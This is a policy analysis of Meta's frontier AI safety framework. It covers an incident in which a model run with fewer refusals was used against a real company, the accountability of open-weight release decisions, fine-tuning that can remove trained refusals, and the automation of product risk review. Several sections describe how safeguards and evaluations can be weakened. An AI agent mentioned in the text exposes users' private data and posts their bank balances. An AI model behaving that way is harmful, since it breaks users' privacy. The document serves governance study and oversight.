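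An unnamed spokesperson spoke for Meta in these articles, and none of them quotes Wang or the director. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Meta's promise of "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", which Meta does not appear to have published. A contractor's mistake may explain the open connection, but Meta chose the contractor, and both officers' work includes testing dangerous models safely. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that none of the AI companies with such incidents had been monitoring their models in real time.

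In a letter of 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked who at Meta may approve running a model with fewer refusals on cyber requests, and whether the teams behind the test had followed Meta's internal reviews (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She also asked for a timeline and any earlier cases. She addressed the letter to Zuckerberg, who has no role in version 2, and requested an answer by 7 September. No reply seems to be public.

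Meta had promised to update a preparedness report promptly when events materially alter its risk assessment, and gave a model's involvement in a "major incident" as an example. There is no sign that it updated the July report. Meta could argue that a partner's mistake reveals nothing new about the model, or that the safeguards in the public version would have prevented the attack, but either argument would be a reason to publish a short update explaining it. An attack on a real company by a model that scored 0.5% on the harder hacking scenarios is at least a reason to ask whether those tests underestimate it. Until Meta confirms which model was involved, it is unclear which report it would have to update.

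Meta has not given the date of the breach. If it happened before 9 July and Meta knew about it by then, it belonged in the July report, because Meta had promised to include evidence of risks from use before release. If it happened later, or Meta learned of it later, the July report was accurate when it came out.

### The delayed launch of Muse

On 15 September Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's Telugu article *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in English. Zuckerberg was arguing that companies can slow down without an industry-wide agreement, so he had a reason to present the delay as a matter of principle.

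Some reports, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), describe Muse as a model. The delayed Muse was more likely the AI agent of that name, which carries out tasks for its users and can make phone calls for them. Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, dates its launch to 8 September, a week before the post. A delay of several months before that date must have begun before Meta disclosed the hacking incident, so the delay was not a response to the incident.

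Zuckerberg wrote "we" and did not say who decided on the delay. Wang is the natural candidate, since he runs the division and was promoting the agent's phone calls on X the day after Zuckerberg's post. But Zuckerberg could have decided himself, or a product team could have asked for more time. Zuckerberg also described the delay as part of Meta's day-to-day work and did not mention the framework or a risk level. The episode suggests that someone at Meta can hold back an important launch, an option that version 2 does not list for the officers.

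The delay did not remove ordinary privacy risks. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees worried that the agent was mixing up people's conversations and exposing private data. Constantin (2026), in *'An extreme privacy violation'*, reports that the agent read Signal messages and posted bank balances, and that Meta called these incidents isolated.

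The framework does not cover privacy failures of this kind, but Meta measured a related weakness in April. On a test of whether models reveal personal information in the wrong setting, Muse Spark improperly disclosed 78.3% of users' details at least once, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. Meta said then that Meta AI did not yet work the way the test assumed. The agent launched five months later probably does, though it may run on a newer model that does better on the test.

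### Which promises Meta has kept

| Promise in version 2 | What Meta has done | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A report for each frontier release | Three reports; none apparent for Muse Spark 1.3 | Mostly |
| Test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Detailed in all three, with some safeguards withheld | Yes |
| An account of the process that recommended release | Full in April, one paragraph in July | Partly |
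| An updated report after a major incident | None apparent after August | Apparently not |
| A published model specification | Still internal in April | Not at launch; unclear since |
| Summaries of internal-use risk for authorities | Nothing public, and Meta did not promise publication | Outsiders cannot tell |
| A protocol for reporting breaches | Still in development in April | Unclear |

A model specification is a document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave, including whether they should accept a shutdown. Meta tested Muse Spark against what it called an internal behavior specification in April, and version 1.1 against a set of alignment principles in July. Meta has not published the specification, so readers cannot judge from the scores whether it is asking for the right behavior.

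Meta has also reported little about its trials before release. It gave a small share of product users early versions of Muse Spark with the biological safeguards already on, and wrote that it would report relevant incidents from such trials for future models. In July it noted that a small group of outside users had tried version 1.1 before launch, but its account of the release process includes no findings from that trial.

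The protocol for reporting breaches would have been useful in August, when an engineer who believed that the test with Irregular had broken Meta's own rules needed a safe way to say so. Under the plan in version 2, however, the report would also have gone to the two officers responsible for the testing.

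## Working out who decides whether model weights are published

Mark Zuckerberg most probably decides whether Meta publishes a model's weights, although no Meta policy gives him that job. Under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, decides whether an advanced model is safe enough to release in the planned form. Outsiders can easily confuse the two decisions because Meta usually announces only the combined result.

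### A safety decision and a business decision

The framework covers only safety. In a note on its risk thresholds, Meta says final deployment decisions "may also consider additional factors" outside the framework. It gives no examples, but the obvious ones are revenue, competition, legal risk and the wish to attract developers. Meta may therefore publish a model rated moderate or lower, but it is not obliged to, and it need not explain a decision to keep the model closed.

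At the start of the process, Meta writes down how it expects to deploy the model. The assessors then test the model against that plan. If the plan is open release, someone at Meta has proposed publishing the weights before either named officer has to rate anything. The framework says only that "we" do this planning, without naming who.

Business arguments can also enter the safety decision. In 2025 Meta wrote that it would weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release any model below the critical level. Version 2 keeps a section on benefits, in which Meta concedes that judging them is partly subjective. Version 2 gives no rule for how much benefit can justify how much risk.

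### How Meta's stated policy changed

In February 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models", in line with the framework's processes. That condition allowed Meta to withhold a model, but open release was clearly the default.

Zuckerberg weakened that default within six months. In a July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Press reports that year described talks at Meta about keeping its largest model closed.

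Version 2 omits the sentence about continuing to release models openly. Meta now puts weights last in a list of things worth sharing, after research papers and preparedness reports, and only "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". The change log does not mention the edit. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model the day after version 2 came out. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but also reported Zuckerberg's promise on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

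Meta kept that promise four months later. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, and said it would also open the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) expected the larger model's weights "in the next few weeks", but they took just over nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced their release on 15 October under a new name, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model.

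Meta now seems to decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights. Muse Spark 1.3 was already available when Meta published the weights of version 1.2. Meta may have a policy of keeping its newest model closed, but it does not appear to have announced one.

### Who is on record making the choice

The evidence for Zuckerberg is the strongest. Yann LeCun, who took part in the executives' 2023 disagreement over publishing Llama 2, says Zuckerberg settled it. Since then Zuckerberg has explained each change of direction under his own name. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) says Muse Glimmer came out with a 6,500-word essay by him, and also mentions his opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* the month before and his interviews with selected outlets. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* says the essay covers Meta's approach to governance and its recommendations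 to the US government.

A chief executive often announces decisions that other people made, so the essay and the posts are weaker evidence than LeCun's account. But LeCun was describing a decision made three years earlier, when other people ran Meta's AI work. Zuckerberg's majority of the shareholder votes is partial evidence of who decides now, since no executive could publish weights against his wishes or keep them private if he insisted.

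The evidence that Wang decides is more recent but less direct. On the day of the Muse Glimmer launch, he separately confirmed that Meta would release "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2", according to Futurum Group. Meta had initially appeared to move away from open models when it rebuilt its AI work under him, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. But Zuckerberg was publicly urging caution about open-sourcing at the time, so Wang may only have carried out a policy that both men supported.

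Wang's promise is also awkward for the framework, because Muse Spark 1.2 was almost certainly advanced enough to need his approval as Chief AI Officer before an open release. If the tests were complete by 10 August, he was announcing a decision he had already made. Otherwise, he had publicly committed to the result of his own review before it was finished. Meta does not seem to have said when the tests ended.

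Some evidence also points to a group of executives. They argued over Llama 2 in 2023, Meta held the reported talks in 2025, and version 2 refers to a central review process that keeps "senior decision-makers" involved throughout. Constellation Research gives commercial reasons for the return to open weights, such as the rising cost of running AI models and business customers' wish to control their own, and these concern product and sales executives as much as researchers. But this evidence shows only that executives discuss the question, and in the one disagreement with a published account of how it ended, Zuckerberg settled it.

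Zuckerberg probably makes the final decision to publish model weights. Wang may advise him and approve the safety case, and other executives may be consulted, but this is a guess based on their jobs and public statements.

### The extra tests for open weights

Under version 2, Meta has to do two things before an open release that it can skip for an ordinary closed one.

If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it has to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further in a dangerous field. It therefore promises to do that training itself and test the result, to find the upper bound of the model's abilities. Meta writes that it "will" do this but only "may" use other techniques, such as testing a version of the model that never refuses. The promise also covers closed models that customers can fine-tune through a paid interface.

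As a result, the same model can get different ratings for closed and open release. Suppose that, as a closed product, it solves 65% of the simple hacking puzzles in its best category, below the 75% at which Meta requires harder tests. If fine-tuning raises that to 80%, Meta must provisionally rate the model high for an open release and hold back that release until the model has taken those tests. Meta could still offer it as a closed product.

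Meta also has to judge an open model's safeguards against stronger attackers. It assumes that attackers of any model can send whatever requests they like and use the best-known tricks for getting around refusals, but attackers of an open model can also change its behavior "through continued training". A safeguard that works only until someone retrains the model should therefore fail.

However, Meta may also consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get enough computing power, restricted materials or laboratory space. It gives no figure for the attacker's budget or skill, so an assessor who imagines a student with one graphics card could approve a model that another assessor, imagining a well-funded criminal group, would reject.

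Finally, Meta gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated preparedness report.

### Which open models Meta assessed

Meta has published the weights of at least four models or model families since it adopted the first framework. The last column is based on the definitions in the framework's two versions and what is known about each model.

| Model | Released | Who assessed it | Published result | Frontier model? |
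|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Not named | No risk level | Unclear under the 2025 text; probably under version 2 |
| Code World Model | September 2025 | Preparedness and AI security teams | Moderate | Not under the 2025 text; arguable under version 2 |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Preparedness team | Moderate or lower, partly inferred | No, according to Meta |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Not named in press reports | Met Meta's release criteria | Almost certainly |

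Version 2 also counts any model trained with at least 10^26 operations as frontier AI. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Code World Model has 32 billion parameters. It learned from 8 trillion tokens and then another 5 trillion, according to *Code World Model*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site. That gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, one-fortieth of the threshold.

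Meta's other small models are also very unlikely to reach the threshold. Muse Glimmer, with about 30 billion parameters, would have needed about 560 trillion training tokens. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time, and would have needed nearly 1,000 trillion. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Version 2 counts this training, but that could hardly close gaps this large. Whether any of these three models counts as frontier AI therefore depends on its abilities.

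### Llama 4

Llama 4 came out two months after the first framework and is the least documented of the four. In the model card, the description published with the weights, Meta reported testing whether the model could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Meta does not seem to have published a preparedness report or assigned a risk level under the framework. It may have done both internally, or concluded that Llama 4 was not advanced enough for the framework to apply.

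The 2025 text supports either view because its introduction and appendix conflict on models that only match the most advanced ones. Llama 4's poor reception, which helped bring on that year's reorganizations, suggests that the model did not surpass the most advanced ones. Under version 2, Meta would also have compared Llama 4 with its own earlier models. Since Meta presumably expected a new generation to be better than the last, it would probably have had to publish a full report.

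### Code World Model

FAIR built Code World Model to predict what programs do when they run, which helps it write and repair code. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) assessed the model before its release. Meta's research page dates the report 24 September 2025. A copy, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), is dated 11 May 2026, probably because Meta posted it again then. The assessment clearly dates from 2025, because the model's technical report, *CWM* (2025), summarizes it and gives the same rating.

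That copy credits two teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs, one for preparedness and one for AI security, and lists Summer Yue as the contact. Three of the researchers on Meta's page, Peter Ney, Cristina Menghini and Nathaniel Li, also worked on the Muse Spark report of April 2026. So at least some of the people who tested Meta's models for catastrophic risk kept doing so through the October 2025 job cuts. This is some of the best public evidence that the duty to assess models remained in place after that reorganization, but it does not show who held the duty before September 2025.

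The assessors compared Code World Model with three open-weight models that anyone could already download. Scores are percentages, and Code World Model's honesty score covers the reasoning it shows to users.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving hacking puzzles within ten attempts (Cybench) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP-Bio) | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
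| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| Staying honest under pressure (MASK) | 55.5 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 87.3 |

None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even with hints. On the virology test, human experts scored 22.0%, close to Code World Model's result. Song and colleagues concluded that Code World Model added no frontier risk beyond what was already available, and rated its risk moderate. They wrote, "We therefore release it as an open-weight model", but did not identify who had approved the release.

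The assessment did not test what someone could do by retraining the model, which is the danger specific to open weights, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledged this gap and described such testing as planned future work, citing OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b as an example. Version 2 rules out that assumption by requiring Meta to consider attackers who can retrain the model. The omission probably did little harm, because Code World Model was weaker in biology than models that people could already retrain, so an attacker had no reason to start with it.

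The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. One of the three comparison models was Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which scored highest of the four models on the WMDP questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Meta was partly measuring the added risk of one release against the risk it had created with another. By repeating this kind of comparison, a company can publish a series of slightly stronger models and count each one as part of the existing risk when it assesses the next.

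Code World Model did not match the most advanced models of its day, so the 2025 framework did not require an assessment. Version 2 might have required one, because it covers models likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in at least one dangerous field. Code World Model solved ten of the forty hacking puzzles, while Llama 4 Maverick solved seven. That difference is small, though, and Maverick did at least as well on the other cyber tests.

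Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) allows only noncommercial research, and users have to share their contact information before downloading the weights. These conditions bind a university or a company that cares about its reputation, but they would not deter someone planning a crime.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta used distillation to train Muse Glimmer to imitate the larger Muse Spark, and released it under a license that allows commercial use. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, states that the model is not frontier AI under version 2 because it is "generally less capable than Muse Spark". The preparedness team assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

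Meta's reason does not quite match its definition, which covers a model that is more capable in any of the dangerous fields, whatever its general performance. Meta's conclusion is still probably right, at least for biology, because Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on the virology test, against 49.7% for Muse Spark in April.

The team tested Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risk and rated that risk moderate or lower. It did not test for cyber risk or loss of control, but inferred the same rating for both because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had that rating. But Meta had assessed Muse Spark as a closed model, without measuring what people could do by retraining it. Anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer, and its model card describes no fine-tuning tests.

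The inference may well be correct, since Muse Spark had failed all the harder hacking scenarios and Muse Glimmer is a smaller model. Meta could have checked it by fine-tuning Muse Glimmer on hacking and running the simple puzzles, at little cost for a company of its size. Version 2 did not require this check because Meta had decided that the model fell outside the definition. The definition matters especially for open models because it determines whether the fine-tuning tests are compulsory, and it depends on how a model compares with Meta's best closed model, which outsiders cannot retrain.

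Meta had a better argument in the same card. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, beat Muse Glimmer on all six biology and chemistry tests Meta listed, so anyone looking for help with a weapon could already download a better model. This is the older kind of reasoning, based on what a model adds to those already available. Meta moved away from it in version 2, when it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", but still uses it for models it considers outside the framework.

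As with Code World Model, Meta named the team that assessed Muse Glimmer but not the person who approved its release. Wang is the most likely approver, as head of the division that published the model. But if Muse Glimmer is not frontier AI, version 2 did not require his approval or the director's.

### What a high rating means for an open release

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated the first Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta could release the model because the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Most of these safeguards work only while Meta runs the model itself. If Meta published the weights, only the trained refusals would remain, and users can remove those by fine-tuning.

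Version 2 does not ban the open release of a high-risk model, but if Meta applies its tests for open weights strictly, a high rating should usually rule it out. In version 2's biology example, a model must still handle 40% of dangerous requests safely when people use typical tricks. Retraining is the most obvious trick for an open model, so the 40% should presumably hold after an attacker has retrained it. Meta did not say so, and left the list of attacks to each preparedness report. If Meta tested only clever prompts, a model could pass even though a few hours of retraining would remove its refusals.

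Meta has a few ways to publish such a model honestly. It could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so attackers have less to recover, and then fine-tune the model to check whether the ability comes back. It could publish a weaker model instead, which is roughly what it did with Muse Glimmer. Or it could argue that retraining the model would cost more than realistic attackers can spend. That argument weakens over time because computing gets cheaper while the weights stay in circulation.

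The question became a practical one with Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of a family whose first model Meta had rated high for biology. Version 2 of the framework covers any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, so Meta should have done the fine-tuning tests and published a report for the open version.

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own, and that Meta said the model had met its release criteria. The article mentions no risk level or approver. Extra safety training helps against careless misuse, but retraining can remove it. Determining whether the safeguards survive modification would require the model's scores in dangerous fields after fine-tuning and its refusal rate after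 someone has tried to train the refusals away.

Meta also made retraining easier. PyTorch, which many developers use to build AI models, supported two kinds of further training for Muse Spark Open from the first day. Developers need these tools to adapt the model, but attackers can use them too. Retraining is still expensive because the model is so large. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and Mint reports that just running it on desktop computers takes two of Apple's most powerful machines with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

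Mint also calls the policy behind the release criteria the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's August model card for Muse Glimmer still used the name Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Mint may have got the name wrong, or Meta may have replaced version 2 between August and October. If Meta replaced it, the officers responsible may have changed too, so anyone relying on version 2 for a release after August should check for a newer version.

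### The case for publishing and the reply to it

Zuckerberg's main argument is that advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). His August essay treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. If only two or three companies controlled the best models, they could raise prices, cut off customers or work closely with one government, but open weights give everyone else an alternative that nobody can withdraw.

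Zuckerberg also makes a national argument. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish strong open models, and Nolan quotes him as wanting the US government to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". He would like developers around the world who build on open models to use American ones.

The argument about power is convincing for most uses of AI. A business that can run its own model has more bargaining power, and a government that can inspect one depends less on a foreign supplier. It is weaker for the catastrophes the framework covers. If one group uses a model to make a biological weapon, millions of other people's access to the same model does not help much, because an attacker can act faster than vaccines and hospitals can respond. The argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the model to find and fix their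 own weaknesses, though only if they get to them before attackers do.

Zuckerberg's national argument supports publishing models that are no more dangerous than the Chinese ones already available. Muse Glimmer is easy to defend on this point. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which does not rule out stronger Chinese ones, but general capability is a poor guide to a model's abilities in biology or hacking. Meta would need to compare Muse Spark Open with Chinese models in those fields, after fine-tuning, to show that releasing it added little risk.

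Meta also gains from open release, because developers who build on its models improve the tools around them and free models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Zuckerberg's arguments may still be right, and some of his critics sell closed models and have an interest in the opposite view. Given Meta's interest, though, the person who most wants to publish the weights should not also decide whether publishing them is safe. Version 2 separates the two roles on paper by giving the safety decision to Wang, but Wang works for Zuckerberg and himself promised the release of Muse Spark 1.2.

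## Separating product risk reviews from the framework

Meta has automated much of its product risk review, the company-wide check of new features for privacy, safety and legal problems. This review is separate from the tests of advanced models that Meta promises in the framework, so press reports about the automation, which began in spring 2025, are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. However, Meta cites the product review in version 2 as one of the supports for the framework.

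### What the review checks and why Meta has to do it

For years, teams of reviewers checked whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. They did this before each feature launched, according to the NPR investigation *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

Meta is legally required to do the privacy part of these reviews. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that barred it from misleading users about privacy. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a settlement with a $5 billion penalty for breaking that order. It alleged, among other things, that Facebook had shared the data of users' friends with outside apps, even if those friends had chosen stricter settings. A federal judge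 approved the settlement in April 2020, and it runs for 20 years.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) explicitly requires Meta to review every change before launch. NPR's sources traced the compulsory reviews to the 2012 agreement, which required a reasonable privacy program but did not explicitly require these reviews. For each new or modified product, Meta must assess the risks to personal information, the safeguards, and whether it has told users enough and obtained any consent it needs. It must also record whether it approved the change, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the change poses a material risk, for example because it involves health data or is aimed at minors, Meta must write a longer statement that lists any safeguards it decided against and explains why.

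The order also specifies who is responsible, in far more detail than either version of the framework. One of the officers in charge must be the Chief Privacy Officer for Product, the post that Michel Protti held in 2025. A committee of independent directors must approve the officer's appointment, and Meta can remove the officer only with a majority vote of that committee. Every quarter, Protti and Mark Zuckerberg must each certify to the FTC that Meta is complying, and either can face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor checks the program every two years and may not rely mainly on managers' claims. By contrast, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under Alexandr Wang, and Meta has announced no similar protection against removal for that post. Meta could have included one in the framework, since it already has a compliance officer who is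 hard to fire.

The FTC order covers only part of the product risk review. In the order, "integrity" means protecting information from corruption or falsification, while Meta uses the word to cover violent content and the spread of falsehoods. The order therefore does not require Meta to review a feature for its effect on misinformation, so Meta has more freedom to change that part of the process.

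### The automation that NPR described

On 31 May 2025 Allyn and Bond, citing internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Protti had announced the change on Meta's internal message board in March, writing that the company was "empowering product teams". A current employee said the rollout sped up through April and May. The Information had already reported some of the changes.

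Under the old process, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it could go out to billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists requirements for dealing with them. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those that carry new kinds of risk or those where the team wants advice, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review.

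Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It also audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has reviewed. According to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, Meta also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program. But the documents showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity. Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions for users in the European Union, so the change may have affected them less.

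A former executive told NPR that "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" meant higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. In his experience, some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more favorable. She thought automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, as long as people checked the systems.

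These views conflict less than they seem to. Most changes to an app are small, and a person reading their thousandth nearly identical form may well do worse than software. The disagreement is over who decides which changes are small. Suppose Meta makes 30,000 changes a year and gives 27,000 of them an instant decision. If teams misjudge one in a hundred of those, 270 risky changes a year reach users before any reviewer sees them. Audits can catch some of them, but only after people have used the feature. Krieger's point about incentives is therefore the strongest criticism, because the people sorting the projects want to launch them.

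EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that AI cannot judge such risks well because the work needs legal, ethical, privacy and security expertise. It cites Meta's chatbots, which engaged in sexual conversations with minors until press reports led Meta to change its rules. Because the problem there was Meta's own rules, the example supports a slightly different point that EPIC also makes, that an automated reviewer will approve a bad product if the rules it applies are bad, even if it applies them perfectly.

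### The October 2025 cuts in the risk department

On 23 October 2025, the day after Meta confirmed about 600 job cuts in Meta Superintelligence Labs, Business Insider reported that the company was also cutting its risk department. Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* summarizes the report. Protti, by then chief compliance and privacy officer for product, had told staff about the risk department cuts in a memo.

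Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes Protti's explanation that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process" and that "we don't need as many roles". Protti didn't say how many jobs were cut. The figure of more than 100 comes from press reports, and Meta has not said how large the department was, so outsiders can't tell what share of its staff it lost.

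Most of the people who lost their jobs had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to insiders cited in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would now check low-risk updates, and people would audit the results later and still review high-risk or novel products. The article also repeats reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. This motive is uncertain, but it fits the incentives that Krieger described in May.

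Meta confirmed the cuts and the memo. Its spokesperson, Thomas Richards, said the restructuring would "reflect the maturity of our program" and let Meta innovate faster while keeping high compliance standards, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

The cuts do not show that Meta broke the FTC order. The order's section on the privacy program does not require a person to carry out each review or set a minimum number of reviewers. It does require Meta to evaluate and adjust the program after material changes to its operations, and replacing reviewers with software should count as one. The outside assessor would be able to check whether Meta did this, but the public cannot.

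The cuts make Meta's promise about novel and complex cases harder to keep. The remaining reviewers may have as much time for difficult projects as before if routine work really disappeared, but otherwise they have less. Meta does not seem to have published the number of human reviews before and after October, which would settle the question.

### What Meta has changed in 2026

In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, published in March, Protti (2026) gave Meta's fullest public account of how it was turning its Privacy Review into a broader, company-wide Risk Review with AI "at its core". Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI now fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems before a product reaches testing. Protti wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

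Protti wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy. It is unclear whether experts check each decision before launch, which would be reassuring, or only check a sample afterwards, as the reports from October suggested. They probably check a sample, because people could hardly check tens of thousands of decisions individually after Meta had cut their jobs, saying it no longer needed them. Protti also wrote that the results were "clear", but he gave no error rates and did not repeat the 90% figure.

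A second 90% figure, from June 2026, concerns content review, the checking of what users post. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed an Axios report on the plan. Meta said AI was already doing half of that work. A content reviewer decides whether a photo or comment breaks Meta's rules, while a product risk reviewer decides whether a new Meta feature is safe to launch. Neither takes part in testing models for dangerous abilities.

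Outside oversight of Meta's products has grown in some areas since then. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* describes a settlement over alleged harm to children and teenagers, which a federal judge approved in August. Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and an independent auditor will check its protections for young users. The audit does not cover Meta's frontier models.

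The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, issued while Lina Khan was chair, would modify the 2020 order. On 12 November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). If Meta wins, the FTC will presumably find it harder to tighten the rules on its own, but the existing duty to review products should remain.

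### A chatbot feature and a new model

Suppose Meta adds a feature to its assistant, Meta AI, that remembers which medicines a user takes and sends reminders. The feature runs on a model Meta has already released. The product team fills in the questionnaire, which would presumably cover what data the feature stores, who can see it and whether minors can use it. The system might then set requirements, such as a clear notice, a delete button and a ban on using the data for advertising. Because the feature handles health information, the FTC order also requires a written statement of the risks and of any safeguards Meta rejected. If the system or the team treats the feature as high-risk, a person should review it too.

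The framework adds almost no requirements for a medicine reminder feature, because reminders do not make the model better at hacking or weapons science. Adding the feature would count as a minor modification, so the model would keep its risk threshold and Meta would have to keep safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones. Meta would not have to write a new preparedness report, and neither Wang nor the director would need to review the feature.

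Under the framework, Meta must test a new, more capable model for dangerous abilities, and Wang and the director must rate the model before Wang approves its release. A questionnaire cannot replace this work, because the developers do not know what the model can do until they test it.

The new model also goes through product risk review when Meta puts it into an app, since that review is mandatory for launches across the company. It could pass the framework and still fail the product review, for instance because it reveals one user's private messages to another.

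| | Product risk review | Framework, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could this launch harm users or break the law? | Could this model help to cause a catastrophe? |
| Usual subject | A new or changed feature | A new frontier model |
| Method | Questionnaire and automated decision, with people for high-risk or novel cases | Tests of dangerous abilities, threat modelling and tests of safeguards |
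| Volume | Tens of thousands a year | Three published reports between April and July 2026 |
| Officer in charge | Chief Compliance and Privacy Officer, Product (Protti) | Chief AI Officer (Wang), with the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Required outside assessor | Yes, for privacy | No |

### Why the 90% figure is not about catastrophic risk

Automating 90% of risk assessments does not mean that software now decides whether a Meta model might help someone build a weapon, though headlines such as TechRepublic's could suggest it. As the table shows, Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year but only a handful of frontier assessments, so the figure would be about 90% whether Meta automated all of the frontier assessments or none.

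The reference to "AI safety" in the documents NPR described is a better reason for concern. Allyn and Bond do not define the term, but they were describing reviews of changes to Meta's apps, so it most likely means checking whether an AI feature could produce harmful content or mislead people. However, the framework was four months old by then, and the documents NPR described do not rule out that some of its assessments went through the same system.

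Later evidence makes it unlikely. Meta's preparedness team kept publishing its own test results after the automation began, and the two named officers decided Muse Spark's risk levels.

Some of those tests are automated, which can add to the confusion. A computer can check whether a model has solved a hacking puzzle, and automating this scoring is harmless if the tests are good and a responsible person decides what the scores mean. In the product review, however, Meta has automated part of the decision itself.

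### Where the two systems meet

In the accountability section of version 2, Meta lists the mandatory risk review right after the duties of the two officers. Meta says the review "demonstrates risks are sufficiently mitigated" and verifies before launch that teams have put safeguards in place. It then cites the internal governance function. Version 2 came out a month after Protti's post, so Meta had already largely automated the review it was citing, but it did not mention the automation.

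If the product review gets worse, the framework could suffer in several ways, including weaker checks that safeguards are in place. For example, the preparedness team might approve Muse Spark on the condition that the app monitors for persistent attempts to get help with weapons. Someone then has to confirm that every version of the app does this. If a product team just ticks a box without checking, the model could reach users without a safeguard that its rating depended on.

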